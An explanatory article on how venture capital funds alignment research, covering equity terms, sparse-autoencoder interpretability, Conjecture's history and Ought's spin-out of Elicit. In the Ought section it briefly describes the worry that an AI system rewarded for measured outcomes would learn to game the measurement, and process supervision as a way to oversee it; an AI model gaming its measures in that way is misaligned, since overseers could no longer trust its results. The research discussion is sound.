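# Venture-funded alignment research companies: Conjecture, Elicit, Goodfire and others as test cases

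## How venture capital pays for research and what it asks in return

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems become very capable. Foundations, universities and the large AI companies have long paid for it. Since 2021, a number of young companies have instead funded their research by selling shares to investors. They include Conjecture, which announced in 2026 that it was shutting down, Elicit, which grew out of a nonprofit, and Goodfire, which investors have valued at more than a billion dollars. Several smaller firms have done the same, and two far larger companies with a declared concern for safety, Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic, have raised billions. Whether selling shares is a good way to fund this work depends on what the research consists of and what investors get in return.

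### What the money pays for

Researchers do not agree on what "alignment" means. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a common definition covers an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists know little about whether today's systems have coherent goals or values, so much current work aims only for AI that behaves as intended. This narrower aim has a commercial advantage because customers can check how a model behaves now but have no way to check what a much more capable successor would do.

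Several of the companies work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network and how that produces its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give one reason for this work: tests of behaviour can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. These are hard to interpret because a single neuron, which supplies one of the numbers, often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond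 to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Barez and colleagues add the condition that turning a feature up or down should change the related behaviour.

The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activity as a few active features at a time. One half, the encoder, takes a list of activations x and gives each of a very large number of candidate features a strength, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. The other half, the decoder, holds a direction for every feature. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, an imitation of x. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

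loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the imitation. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that without the penalty the autoencoder could memorise its data and separate nothing. Setting λ too high makes the autoencoder lose information, and setting it too low leaves so many features active that a person can make little of them. The standard penalty adds up the strengths of the active features rather than counting them, because the count changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. This penalty also weakens features that are really present, which several newer designs are designed to correct.

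In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Others responded to deception or to security holes in code, and the team could change the model's output by adjusting a feature's strength. These methods could become a product for inspecting what a model is doing and adjusting it without retraining.

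Researchers dispute how faithfully such features describe a model. In the same experiment, roughly 65% of the largest autoencoder's features never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from 16 million features, its predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance, and the fourth found 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones, 0.87 against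 0.90 on a standard measure of interpretability. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model actually uses. The method is still widely used. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

Experiments on small models need little hardware. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on one graphics processor in about 12 hours, and He and colleagues used 14 processors for their whole set. Work on the largest models costs far more, but a small research company's main expense is likely to be salaries.

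### Grants and equity

A foundation's grant pays for a piece of work or an organisation's general costs. The foundation does not expect the money back and gets no share of the organisation. Its power comes from deciding whether to renew the grant, so a group with only one or two funders has to keep them convinced.

Venture capital is money from funds or individuals that buy equity in young companies and expect most of their gain from a few large successes. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, calls this expectation the bedrock of start-up finance, since most of the companies in a typical portfolio fail. Equity is part ownership of the company, usually with votes attached, and the company never has to repay the money. Investors recover it, with a gain if all goes well, through an exit, which means a sale of the company or a stock market listing. Weiss reports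 that between 2011 and 2023 American start-ups took on average five to six years from their first venture money to a sale, and five to eight years to a listing. Before an exit, the company usually sells more shares in further rounds, with names such as seed, Series A and Series B.

Very young companies often begin with a SAFE, a simple agreement for future equity. The investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The start-up investor Y Combinator introduced the contract in 2013. In an example from Y Combinator's *The SAFE*, a company that wants $1 million for 15% of its shares sets a ceiling of about $6.7 million on the valuation at which the money converts to shares. Carta's *Pre-money vs. post-money SAFEs* (2026) explains that a SAFE carries no interest and has no maturity date. It therefore puts little pressure on a research team until the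 next funding round.

That round also brings dilution, the fall in a holder's percentage when the company issues new shares. Y Combinator's *Post-Money Safe User Guide* gives an example in which SAFE investors go from 15% to 9.09% after a Series A that dilutes them by 39.41%. Their stake may still be worth more than before if the share price has risen enough. Founders' share of the votes shrinks in the same way, so each round leaves a founder slightly less able to protect a research programme by outvoting everyone else.

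Investors in a priced round normally receive preferred stock, which comes with a liquidation preference, the right to a fixed sum from an exit before founders and staff receive anything. The standard sum equals the amount invested. Suppose an investor has paid $10 million for 20% of a company that then sells for $30 million. A 20% share of the price would be $6 million, so the investor takes the $10 million preference and leaves $20 million for the other shareholders. If the price is above $50 million, the investor does better by converting to common stock and taking 20%. The preference reduces the investor's loss in a poor outcome, but the gains that make venture investing worthwhile come only from converting after a large success.

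Investors gain some control over a company when they fund it. Weiss writes that each investor who leads a major round usually gets a board seat, and that investors may hold a majority by the later stages. Y Combinator's *Series A Term Sheet Template* gives founders two board seats and investors one. Founders most often lose control at Series A by accepting a board of two founders, two investors and one independent member, which can dismiss them from their own company. Even Y Combinator's founder-friendly template lets investors veto new financing or a sale. Weiss considers informal power at least as important, because people who control the money a company will need next can influence its decisions without winning a vote.

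Some founders register as a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Delaware, where most start-ups incorporate, legally protects directors' decisions about that balance if they are informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgment. Weiss doubts that the form adds much. Directors of an ordinary corporation can already spend money on safety if they believe it serves shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. The form also leaves the balance to the directors, so a board has wide room to favour revenue. Public benefit corporations remain uncommon. Between 2013 and 2019, those in Delaware received 707 investments, while venture capitalists made about 50,000 investments overall.

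### The arithmetic of one investment

In a hypothetical example, an investor pays $10 million for 20% of a research company, valuing it at $50 million. Later rounds dilute the investor's stake to 10%. To get back $100 million, ten times the original investment, the investor needs the company to exit at $1 billion. Without the dilution, an exit at $500 million would be enough.

Venture investors seek tenfold returns because their successes have to make up for their failures. A fund might invest $10 million in each of ten companies. If seven return nothing, two return the amount invested and one returns tenfold, the fund ends with $120 million. Over eight years, that is a gain of little more than 2% a year. An investor with a portfolio like this has good reason to turn down a company that could sell for $100 million at most, however useful its research.

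The company has much less time. With 22 staff who cost $200,000 a year each, it spends $4.4 million a year, so the $10 million lasts about 27 months. Spending another $1 million a year on computing would cut that to 22 months. The founders have to start raising the next round before the money runs out, because a round takes months and investors demand better terms from a company that is nearly out of cash. Keeping the same 22 people for five years, the early end of the usual time to an exit, takes $22 million, so the company has to raise another $12 million from sales or new shares.

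Research that earns nothing must help the company win customers, raise another round or find a buyer. Customers pay for something that works on their own models or data, and researchers who spend time adapting it for them have less time for open questions. Striking papers may persuade the next investors for a time, but most will eventually ask about revenue. A buyer may want only the staff or one technique and have no use for the rest of the research programme.

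Seeking a return need not conflict with alignment research. A business that pays for a tool to catch deceptive behaviour in its AI systems is funding such research, and the founders may learn more from that customer's problems than from a laboratory exercise. Weiss makes a related point that safety features can raise a company's value by lowering the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. Conflict arises when the benefits of research come late or go to everyone, as with a method for controlling systems that nobody has built yet, or a finding that rivals can use for free once it is public. Some investors say they invest partly out of concern about AI risk, and they may accept worse odds of a return on such work, but whoever leads the next funding round may not share that concern.

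### What would count for and against equity

The first test of equity funding is the research it produces. Equity works well if a company publishes methods or results that people elsewhere use, and if grants probably would not have paid for them, or not as soon. It works badly if most of the money goes into a product and the publications serve as advertising. The amount of research is weak evidence, since a company with $10 million should produce more than a group with $1 million.

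It is harder to establish that a company dropped research because of product pressure, meaning the demands on staff time and the influence on research choices that come from needing customers or another funding round. Companies can also abandon a line of work for good scientific reasons, and the results of Korznikov and colleagues would be a reasonable basis for spending less on sparse autoencoders. Stronger evidence of product pressure would be a change of direction that coincided with a new product or a failed funding round, or a statement from the founders that money was the cause. A company that kept up research without customers while money was short would be evidence against the effect.

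Survival matters because a research group that closes loses its staff and much of what they know. But venture-backed companies usually close, so one failure is weak evidence about whether alignment research suits venture funding. A company can also survive by giving up the research investors first paid for, and its survival is then evidence against using equity to fund that research.

The last test is control at the exit, meaning who decides on a sale and what happens afterwards to the staff, the code and any unpublished findings. The public benefit form may matter more in a sale than in daily operations. Weiss notes that when an ordinary Delaware corporation is about to be sold for cash, its directors generally may consider only shareholders' interests, whereas the statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance those interests with others. Equity would pass this test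 if people committed to the research could refuse a buyer who meant to end it. It would fail if investors could outvote them or a lack of money forced them to sell.

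## Conjecture from its founding in 2022 to its winding-down in 2026

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture on 8 April 2022. Leahy and Black had helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built some of the earliest large language models that anyone could download. Alfour had run a software firm of more than 30 people that worked on the Tezos cryptocurrency. The three founders based the company in London and drew their early staff mainly from EleutherAI and independent alignment researchers.

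### A research company that meant to sell products

In its launch post, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, Conjecture (2022) said that a for-profit company with products on the market was the best way to reach its goals. The founders thought such a company could increase its funding quickly and give its researchers as much freedom as possible. If many investors wanted shares, the company could choose those who supported its mission, and could then promise researchers years to develop an idea. The first backers, including the founders of the payments company Stripe and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, left Conjecture's founders in complete control.

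Asked about the plan, the company said that venture money had come with fewer conditions than some of its people had expected. It might have chosen another route if the conditions had been stricter or if it had expected more time before advanced AI arrived. It wanted to reach a billion dollars as fast as possible while giving up as little control as it could. The products would be subscription software running on its own models. Separate teams would build the software, so the founders expected it to take little engineering time away from research.

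The weak point in this plan was the second funding round, when a company with no revenue would have only its research to show investors.

Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous assessment from June 2023, the team grew from four people in late 2021 to at least 22, most of whom joined during 2022. The company had advertised pay comparable to that of the largest American technology firms. Even at $200,000 per person, salaries alone would use up the money in a little over two years, so Conjecture had about that long to find customers, raise more or shrink.

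### Simulators and polytopes

The founders expected advanced AI to come soon, from larger versions of existing neural networks. They wanted to study those networks without building more powerful ones. Conjecture planned to develop interpretability methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training. One idea was to train a language model to label the neurons of another. Other staff would look for better ways to think about language models or search past alignment research for ideas abandoned too early. The company also planned to host outside researchers and run Refine, an incubator for new researchers.

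Conjecture's best-received output was "Simulators", a post by janus, a pseudonym that two staff members shared. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and the post proposed thinking of the trained model as a simulator rather than as the goal-pursuing agent imagined in much of the earlier writing on AI risk. Given the opening of an interview, the model continues with the questions of a plausible interviewer and the answers of a plausible guest. These characters, which janus called simulacra, may have aims, but the model need not share them, and a different opening would produce different characters. On this view, a researcher would do better to ask which characters a given text will produce and how they will behave than to ask what the model wants.

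The anonymous critics found this helpful, especially for newcomers, but thought that most language model researchers already saw the models in much the same way. They objected more strongly to the post's speculative ending, where janus suggested with some confidence, but without a rigorous argument or an experiment, that a large enough model playing the part of a superintelligent AI would actually be superintelligent.

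The polytope lens, which the company published in September 2022, was an attempt to find a better unit of analysis than the neuron. In many networks a neuron computes max(0, w·x + b). It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Each neuron in the first layer therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. The boundaries of many neurons together cut the space into a great number of flat-sided regions, which mathematicians call polytopes. Within one region the same neurons are on throughout, so the whole network reduces to a single linear function. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show this:

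f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1)

Here f(x) is 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 2 − x when x is above 1. The first neuron is on in both the second and third regions, so its on-off state can't distinguish them, even though the function rises in one and falls in the other. The on-off pattern of both neurons distinguishes all three regions. The hope was that a region would correspond to one concept more often than a neuron does.

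Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported some support for this in *Conjecture*, the company's retrospective on its first eight months. They found that regions mixed unrelated concepts less than neurons did, but they could not name a way to use the result to interpret a network better. One difficulty is that there are too many regions to inspect one by one. A single layer of n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

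### The founders' verdict after eight months

In an unusually self-critical retrospective published on 23 November 2022, Leahy and colleagues wrote that most of their efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They had found no new method that made networks easier to interpret, and their work with other organisations had not slowed the growth of AI capabilities relative to safety. They counted only "woah, that really works" results as progress, a standard few research groups of any sort would meet in their first year.

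By this standard, Conjecture judged that the polytope work had been of negligible practical use so far, and said it had spent too long polishing the work. "Simulators" had been popular, but it had taken months, and experienced researchers who had their own intuitions about language models did not find the framing helpful. The philosophical work had mostly described why alignment is hard. Refine had guided five people through developing a research agenda. It had given them a better grasp of the field but had not produced the radically different agendas the company wanted, and the company would not run a second group in the foreseeable future.

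The founders were happier with the company itself. Its small engineering team had built systems for running and studying large language models that the founders thought comparable to those of many large industry laboratories. Conjecture had also become stable enough to be the legal and financial host of two London training programmes for alignment researchers, a SERI MATS cohort and ARENA. Leahy and colleagues called this a bright spot, though they described it as support for alignment research rather than progress in it.

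Conjecture's founders said they had first approached the established funders of alignment research, which took senior staff far more time than expected. For a few months they also steered their research towards what those funders would understand and like, which slowed it down. This was the first distortion of their research that the founders admitted to, and it came from seeking money from people who shared their mission, rather than from the investors or customers that commentators on venture funding usually worry about.

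Conjecture concluded that it should have built products earlier and put more effort into raising venture capital, because it thought alignment funding was too scarce for the growth it wanted. That funding had just become scarcer. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and with it the FTX Future Fund, a large new source of grants for alignment work. Critics add that Conjecture had tried to raise a Series B from investors in the effective altruism movement, whose members have funded much alignment research, and that the round largely failed. If so, the company turned to ordinary venture investors partly because sympathetic ones had turned it down.

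At the same time, Conjecture replaced long research projects with short experiments. The founders said the interpretability team had learned more in two months of working this way than in the previous six. They also decided to publish sooner, with less polish, and to stop pursuing many research directions at once. Leahy and colleagues still believed that pursuing many directions had the best chance of success, but wrote that limited funding made it sensible to concentrate on one agenda.

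Other researchers received the retrospective warmly, with reservations. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agreed that Conjecture had not yet addressed the core of the alignment problem. He welcomed the plan to publish short experiments, which academics often hold back for fear that a rival will finish the work first. The alignment researcher Alex Flint said that progress in the field had usually come from long periods of thinking about a problem, and asked how the company chose what to work on in a two-week sprint. Ben Pace, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, had been pleasantly surprised by the research but thought that publishing products might be "the beginning of the end". Pace guessed that a product would need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and that the organisation would not be focused on alignment during that time. But Pace was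 not sure what else a company should do if wealthy donors would not fund it.

### Cognitive emulation

In February 2023 Conjecture published its new main research direction, cognitive emulation (CoEm). It described the goal as systems whose limits people could predict, not an aligned artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The founders considered this far easier than full alignment and a useful step towards it. If engineers know for certain what a system cannot do, it is less urgent for them to know what it is trying to do.

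The system would stay within its limits by reasoning as a person does. An ordinary chess program finds good moves by methods that a grandmaster may be unable to follow. A successful CoEm, according to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Similarly, a language model asked to decide an insurance claim can give a verdict at once, but its explanation may have little to do with how it reached that verdict. The system Conjecture wanted would check the dates of the policy, then the list of exclusions, then the size of the loss, in steps that a claims handler would recognise and could correct.

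Cognitive emulation would be valuable if it worked, but the proposal left open how to make the reasoning within each step understandable. Conjecture later said that it was building the system on top of its own large language models, whose reasoning nobody can follow. If a model performs each step, the step may hide reasoning of its own, and readable sentences between steps do not prove that those sentences determined the result. Making the steps small enough to check could remove this problem, but it might also remove much of the ability that makes language models useful, since a good deal of it seems to lie in things people do without being able to say how.

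Outsiders wanted to know how Conjecture would deal with these difficulties. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, a dated list of forum posts, includes three posts of questions or responses to the proposal within two months of its publication. In June, the critics reported that the company had not answered requests for a concrete research path or for the assumptions behind the plan. They called the project incredibly ambitious and likely to need huge amounts of effort and talent. They also thought it resembled process-based supervision, an existing approach in which people judge each step of a model's work and not only the outcome. Conjecture withheld details under its policy on infohazards, true information whose spread could cause harm, so outsiders could not judge whether the difficulties had answers.

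Several of the researchers behind the earlier work had left by then. The two people who wrote as janus left in late 2022, before the company had published its new direction, so they may have had other reasons. After the turn to cognitive emulation, many of the interpretability researchers also left, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. One was Lee Sharkey, who had contributed to the polytope paper and led a December 2022 report on sparse autoencoders, a line of work that later grew well beyond Conjecture. The company lost the people who knew most about its first agenda within about a year of hiring them. A university group that changed direction might have lost them too, but a lecturer with a permanent post can keep working on a topic after the department loses interest, which staff at a company with one agenda and limited money usually can't do.

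Conjecture also posted less on LessWrong after August 2023. Of the 59 posts by or about the company on LessWrong's list, 56 date from the 17 months between April 2022 and August 2023. Only three come from the following 16 months, and one of those is an outsider's guess at what the company was trying to do. The company may have done good work in private or put it on its own website, and the list includes podcasts and announcements as well as research. Still, from late 2023 researchers elsewhere had little new published work from Conjecture to build on.

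### From transcription to enterprise software

By November 2022, the founders had begun assembling a product team under a separate brand, Lemma Labs. They planned to build several demonstrations quickly and test which ones outside users liked. Leahy and colleagues promised that this would not take resources away from research, and that they would not build models beyond the state of the art for the sake of a product.

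In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a transcription service for individual subscribers. The critics found it easy to use but, as far as they could tell, no more powerful than Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI had already released for anyone to run. Several established companies sold similar services. Verbalize had no obvious connection with alignment, so it could help Conjecture's research only by making money. A few months after its release, the critics doubted that it had achieved any commercial success.

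Outsiders guessed that about a third of the 22 staff, or roughly seven people, were working on products. Even so, that share is hard to reconcile with the promise made the previous November, because every salary came out of the same $10 million. Separate teams keep engineers from being pulled off their research day to day, but the company still has to choose whether its next hire will be a researcher or a product developer.

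With its next products, Conjecture tried to sell the research direction itself. In a February 2024 post marking its second anniversary, the company presented cognitive emulation (CoEm) as the AI that businesses wanted to buy, and mentioned its first enterprise customers. It argued that companies want a system that carries out instructions exactly, and that a CoEm that could do a task once could do it any number of times without fault. This was a much stronger promise than the previous year's proposal of a system with predictable limits, which may still make mistakes within those limits. Faultless repetition would appeal to customers, but it would require solving reliability problems that the original proposal had not claimed to solve.

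In December 2024 the company published a long "roadmap" for what it now called cognitive software. Built In's *Conjecture*, an undated entry in a directory of employers, lists 17 employees and describes a business that helped large enterprises raise their productivity. In 2022 the founders had planned to fund their research by selling unrelated software, but by 2024 the plan was to sell the results of the research itself. That left no income for research customers did not want, and the interpretability and conceptual work of 2022 would have been hard to sell.

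### The critique of June 2023

The two anonymous critics, who withheld their names for professional reasons, described themselves as a technical safety researcher and a non-technical person with experience of the effective altruism community. Their claims about the company's finances and intentions rest partly on private conversations that readers cannot check. Their judgement of the research is easier to verify because it concerns public posts.

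The first version of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* said that Conjecture's publications, taken together, would at best equal a workshop paper, a preliminary report presented at one of the smaller meetings around a conference. It was edited a few days later to say that the work would not reach even that standard. The critique listed unclear assumptions, selective evidence and isolated observations that nobody had followed up. It rated two papers from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had also hired people with little research experience, as more original and more rigorous. The comparison offers some evidence about equity as a source of funds, but Redwood also had plenty of money, and the difference may come from the groups' leadership rather than their funders.

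The critics also thought that Conjecture had hired too many people before it had a promising result. The usual advice to start-ups is to stay small until customers want the product, because a large team finds it harder to change course and people begin to defend their projects. The critics argued that this matters even more in alignment research, because a researcher may go for years without a signal like sales to show whether the work is on the right track. They said that growth had slowed in 2023 because the company could not raise enough money for its plans.

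A commenter who had never worked at Conjecture thought the criticism unfair to a company looking for a rare large success. The commenter argued that such a search produces little until it succeeds, and that punishing early failure would push everyone towards small, safe projects. The company had labelled its posts as preliminary and did not intend them as conference papers. Another commenter replied that this argument could justify funding anyone, and that people seeking support for a long shot have to give reasons to expect their particular team to succeed. The critics said that they liked long shots, but that $10 million and some 20 staff was a lot to devote to speculation alone.

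Venture investors also back long shots and may tolerate research failures, but they need the rare success to make money, which a breakthrough in alignment research may not do.

The critics argued that pursuing profit could conflict with safety. If Conjecture built a popular product on its own language models, a competitor could copy it and run the copy on a stronger model from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train stronger models itself, joining the race it had warned about, or buy access from a frontier lab and give up part of its revenue. The critics saw no solid plan for avoiding this choice. They proposed a provision to transfer voting power to an outside board once the company passed a certain valuation or advanced AI seemed near. Disagreement about the existing investors was sharper. The critics assumed that many of them cared little about alignment, while the first commenter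 had heard from people at the company that it had chosen investors who understood the mission.

Conjecture refused to answer point by point and called the critique a hit piece. Its leaders said the critique relied on outdated plans and on confidential discussions with FTX's grantmakers, which the critics denied. Conjecture's leaders agreed that the research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so in public. On commercial pressure, they argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors or the market demanded it, and that anyone worried about a race should campaign for a ban. That may be right about the large companies, but the reply offered no plan for how a small company with a few customers would keep its research going.

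The critics worried that Conjecture would probably run into difficulties with its products and turn to larger language models to improve them. The company later described its models as state of the art, but it had raised about $10 million when others were raising billions, so it could hardly have added much to the AI race.

### Leahy's turn to policy and the end of the company

The reply to the critics shows how much the founders' views had changed by mid-2023. When they started the company they were, in the words of Leahy and colleagues, "initially dismissive" of the idea that anyone could get AI developers to coordinate, but eight months later they were working on coordination. In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in November he attended the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government organised.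 By then he was also working with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and criticising the large AI companies for trying to escape regulation.

While still running Conjecture, Leahy wrote in a forum discussion that technical alignment research and work on a mechanism to stop reckless developers were both necessary, but that without such a mechanism, all the technical alignment research in the world would be irrelevant. He did most of his own work on such a mechanism through ControlAI.

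In March 2026 Leahy announced, in a retrospective on his website, that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had advised. According to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, he is now its executive director for the United States, works on policy and has briefed several governments on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* states that the organisation wants governments to prohibit the development of such AI.

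The need for money explains much of how Conjecture's research changed between late 2022 and 2024. A failed funding round, a new product team and a narrower research agenda came close together, and the founders said they narrowed the agenda because funds were limited. They then chose a direction they could offer to businesses. But they also had scientific reasons to give up the first agenda, which by their own account had produced nothing that made a network easier to interpret. And the shortage began with alignment funders, who had turned the company down before customers could influence it. As a nonprofit, Conjecture would have depended entirely on those same funders.

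Lack of money explains the end less completely. The company lasted for more than three years after the failed round, longer than $10 million would have supported the 2023 team, so it must have found other income or cut its costs. Leahy's change of mind about policy explains where he went better than it explains the timing, because he had been calling for drastic restrictions since 2023 while still running the company. The most likely explanation combines the two. Cognitive emulation had not become as large a business as the founders had hoped, or produced a public result that other researchers took up, and Leahy, who thought politics would decide the matter, had less and less reason to keep trying. With strong revenue, the company could have replaced him as chief executive and continued, though it might well have done so as a seller of enterprise software, with even less alignment research.

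## Ought and Elicit: a nonprofit turns its product into a company in 2023

Unlike Conjecture, which was a company from the start, Elicit began inside Ought, a nonprofit that spent donations on alignment research. Ought turned that research into a tool for reading scientific papers. In 2023 it sold the tool to a new company, which most of Ought's staff then joined. Investors put money in once the tool had users, after donors had funded its riskiest years.

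### Splitting a judgement into small steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford University, had set up Ought by early 2018. People can train an AI system by rating its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Stuhlmüller and his colleagues wanted to know whether people could judge harder answers by dividing the judgement into steps, each small enough for someone to complete without seeing the rest. They called this factored cognition.

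Ought tested an assumption that two proposals for aligning very capable systems depended on. In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can hand parts of a question to many copies of an earlier model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. Ought used people in place of the models, and Owain Evans, a member of its board, noted that its early experiments involved no machine learning.

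In a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought staff gave the example of asking whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the people treating them knew who was getting the real treatment. One way to split this question is to ask about the patients and the staff separately. The question about patients leads to whether the study used a placebo, and then to whether a particular paragraph states that it did, which a model can answer from a few lines of text. The model returns a confidence level and the phrases it relied on. Anyone who doubts the final answer can trace the steps to the paragraph where the reasoning went wrong.

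Ought (2020) tried the method on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. The judges had not read the review, and each saw one step at a time. Some rated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true, and others rated how likely a subclaim was based on its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

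The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, for 69% accuracy. But the researchers chose the rule for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data. Choosing a rule the same way for judges who saw only the claim gave 55% accuracy, and under another reasonable rule the two-level arguments gave only 59%. Rejecting every claim would have given 51%. The experiment also could not show that two levels of argument worked better than one.

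Many true claims failed because an argument passed only if judges passed every step. If judges pass each valid step 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a four-step argument for a true claim passes about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Splitting a question further adds steps that can fail, so it helps only if judges make few enough errors on the smaller steps to offset the larger number of them.

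Some false claims got through for a more worrying reason. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", and only details scattered through the review made it clear that they were adults. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole text, Ought described such cases as

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

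A judge who sees only q can reason perfectly and still get the answer wrong, because the split removes the evidence. Ought's researchers proposed larger arguments and rebuttals in the experts' own words, but had not tried them when they published. A reader of Evans's post later asked what had happened to the work and what that implied for alignment schemes of this kind.

### From film reviews to scientific papers

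Ought also worked on forecasting. It built a software library called Ergo and concluded that, for many questions, the main constraint was the research behind a forecast, not the software for making one. During 2021 it therefore built Elicit, which searched for papers on a question and summarised them by chaining together small language model tasks. Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users by April 2022 and about 10,000 by August.

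Ought now referred to factored cognition as process supervision. Ought (2022) contrasted two ways of building an adviser for business decisions. One trains a network on what later proved profitable, so it learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight. The other imitates actions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to examine them, judges to be good beforehand. Ought preferred the second because the outcomes of long-range forecasts and policy decisions arrive too late to train on. It also feared that a system rewarded for measured results would learn to game the measurement.

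The main technical publication from this period was *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). Its method starts with a simple split of the task into steps, such as finding the section of a paper most likely to mention a placebo and then extracting the description. A developer runs the steps on papers whose correct answers are known, traces each failure to the step that caused it, and splits or repairs that step. The team publicly released ICE, its software for tracing these failures. On new test papers, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about papers on language processing.

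These gains are large, but the researchers had the correct answers available, whereas the alignment problem concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. Reppert and colleagues also wrote that splitting the tasks helped mostly by letting the model use long texts better, which later models can largely do without such help. The researchers expected that without better tools, training on outcomes would eventually outperform process supervision by a wide margin.

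Other groups also took up the idea. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on each step of a solution worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone. *Thoughts on process based supervision*, on the Alignment Forum, cites Ought's post but traces the idea mainly to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on Ought's board. A January 2025 update adds that the idea is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ought was one of several contributors, and it did all of its own work on the idea while it was a charity.

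The staff built a product partly because they thought their research approach, which relied on steps of reasoning that people endorse, would be hard to develop without users who cared about good reasoning. They also hoped Elicit would prove that a safer design could compete, so that other developers would copy it out of self-interest. They said they would probably not be building a product if they were working on a more theoretical alignment problem.

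### The sale

In April 2022 a reader of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked whether Ought had considered putting less weight on commercial success. Ought staff replied, "We're a non-profit so have no obligation to make a commercially successful product." That August they were collecting donations from users and considering paid spin-offs, such as a service for organisations that wanted to run Elicit on their own documents. By September 2023 all of Elicit had moved out of the nonprofit and into a new company.

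Ought lost its largest donor in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with FTX. By that July, according to its profile on the EA Forum, Ought had received $5 million from the Future Fund, more than $3.1 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Ought Inc* show net assets of $5.7 million at the end of February 2023, after a year in which Ought spent $3.1 million. At that rate it could have continued for about 22 months, so it did not have to sell at once, but it could not have grown much without new donors.

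Ought's board explained the move in an announcement on 25 September 2023, saying that a separate public benefit corporation could raise money and expand the work (Ought, 2023). The board did not mention FTX. Elicit bought the intellectual property and took on most of the staff. Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who the board said had no conflicting interest in the new company, made the decision with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. These precautions were necessary because a US charity may not sell its property to insiders for less than it is worth. Stuhlmüller, who went on to lead Elicit, had handed the role of Ought's chief executive to Evans in August.

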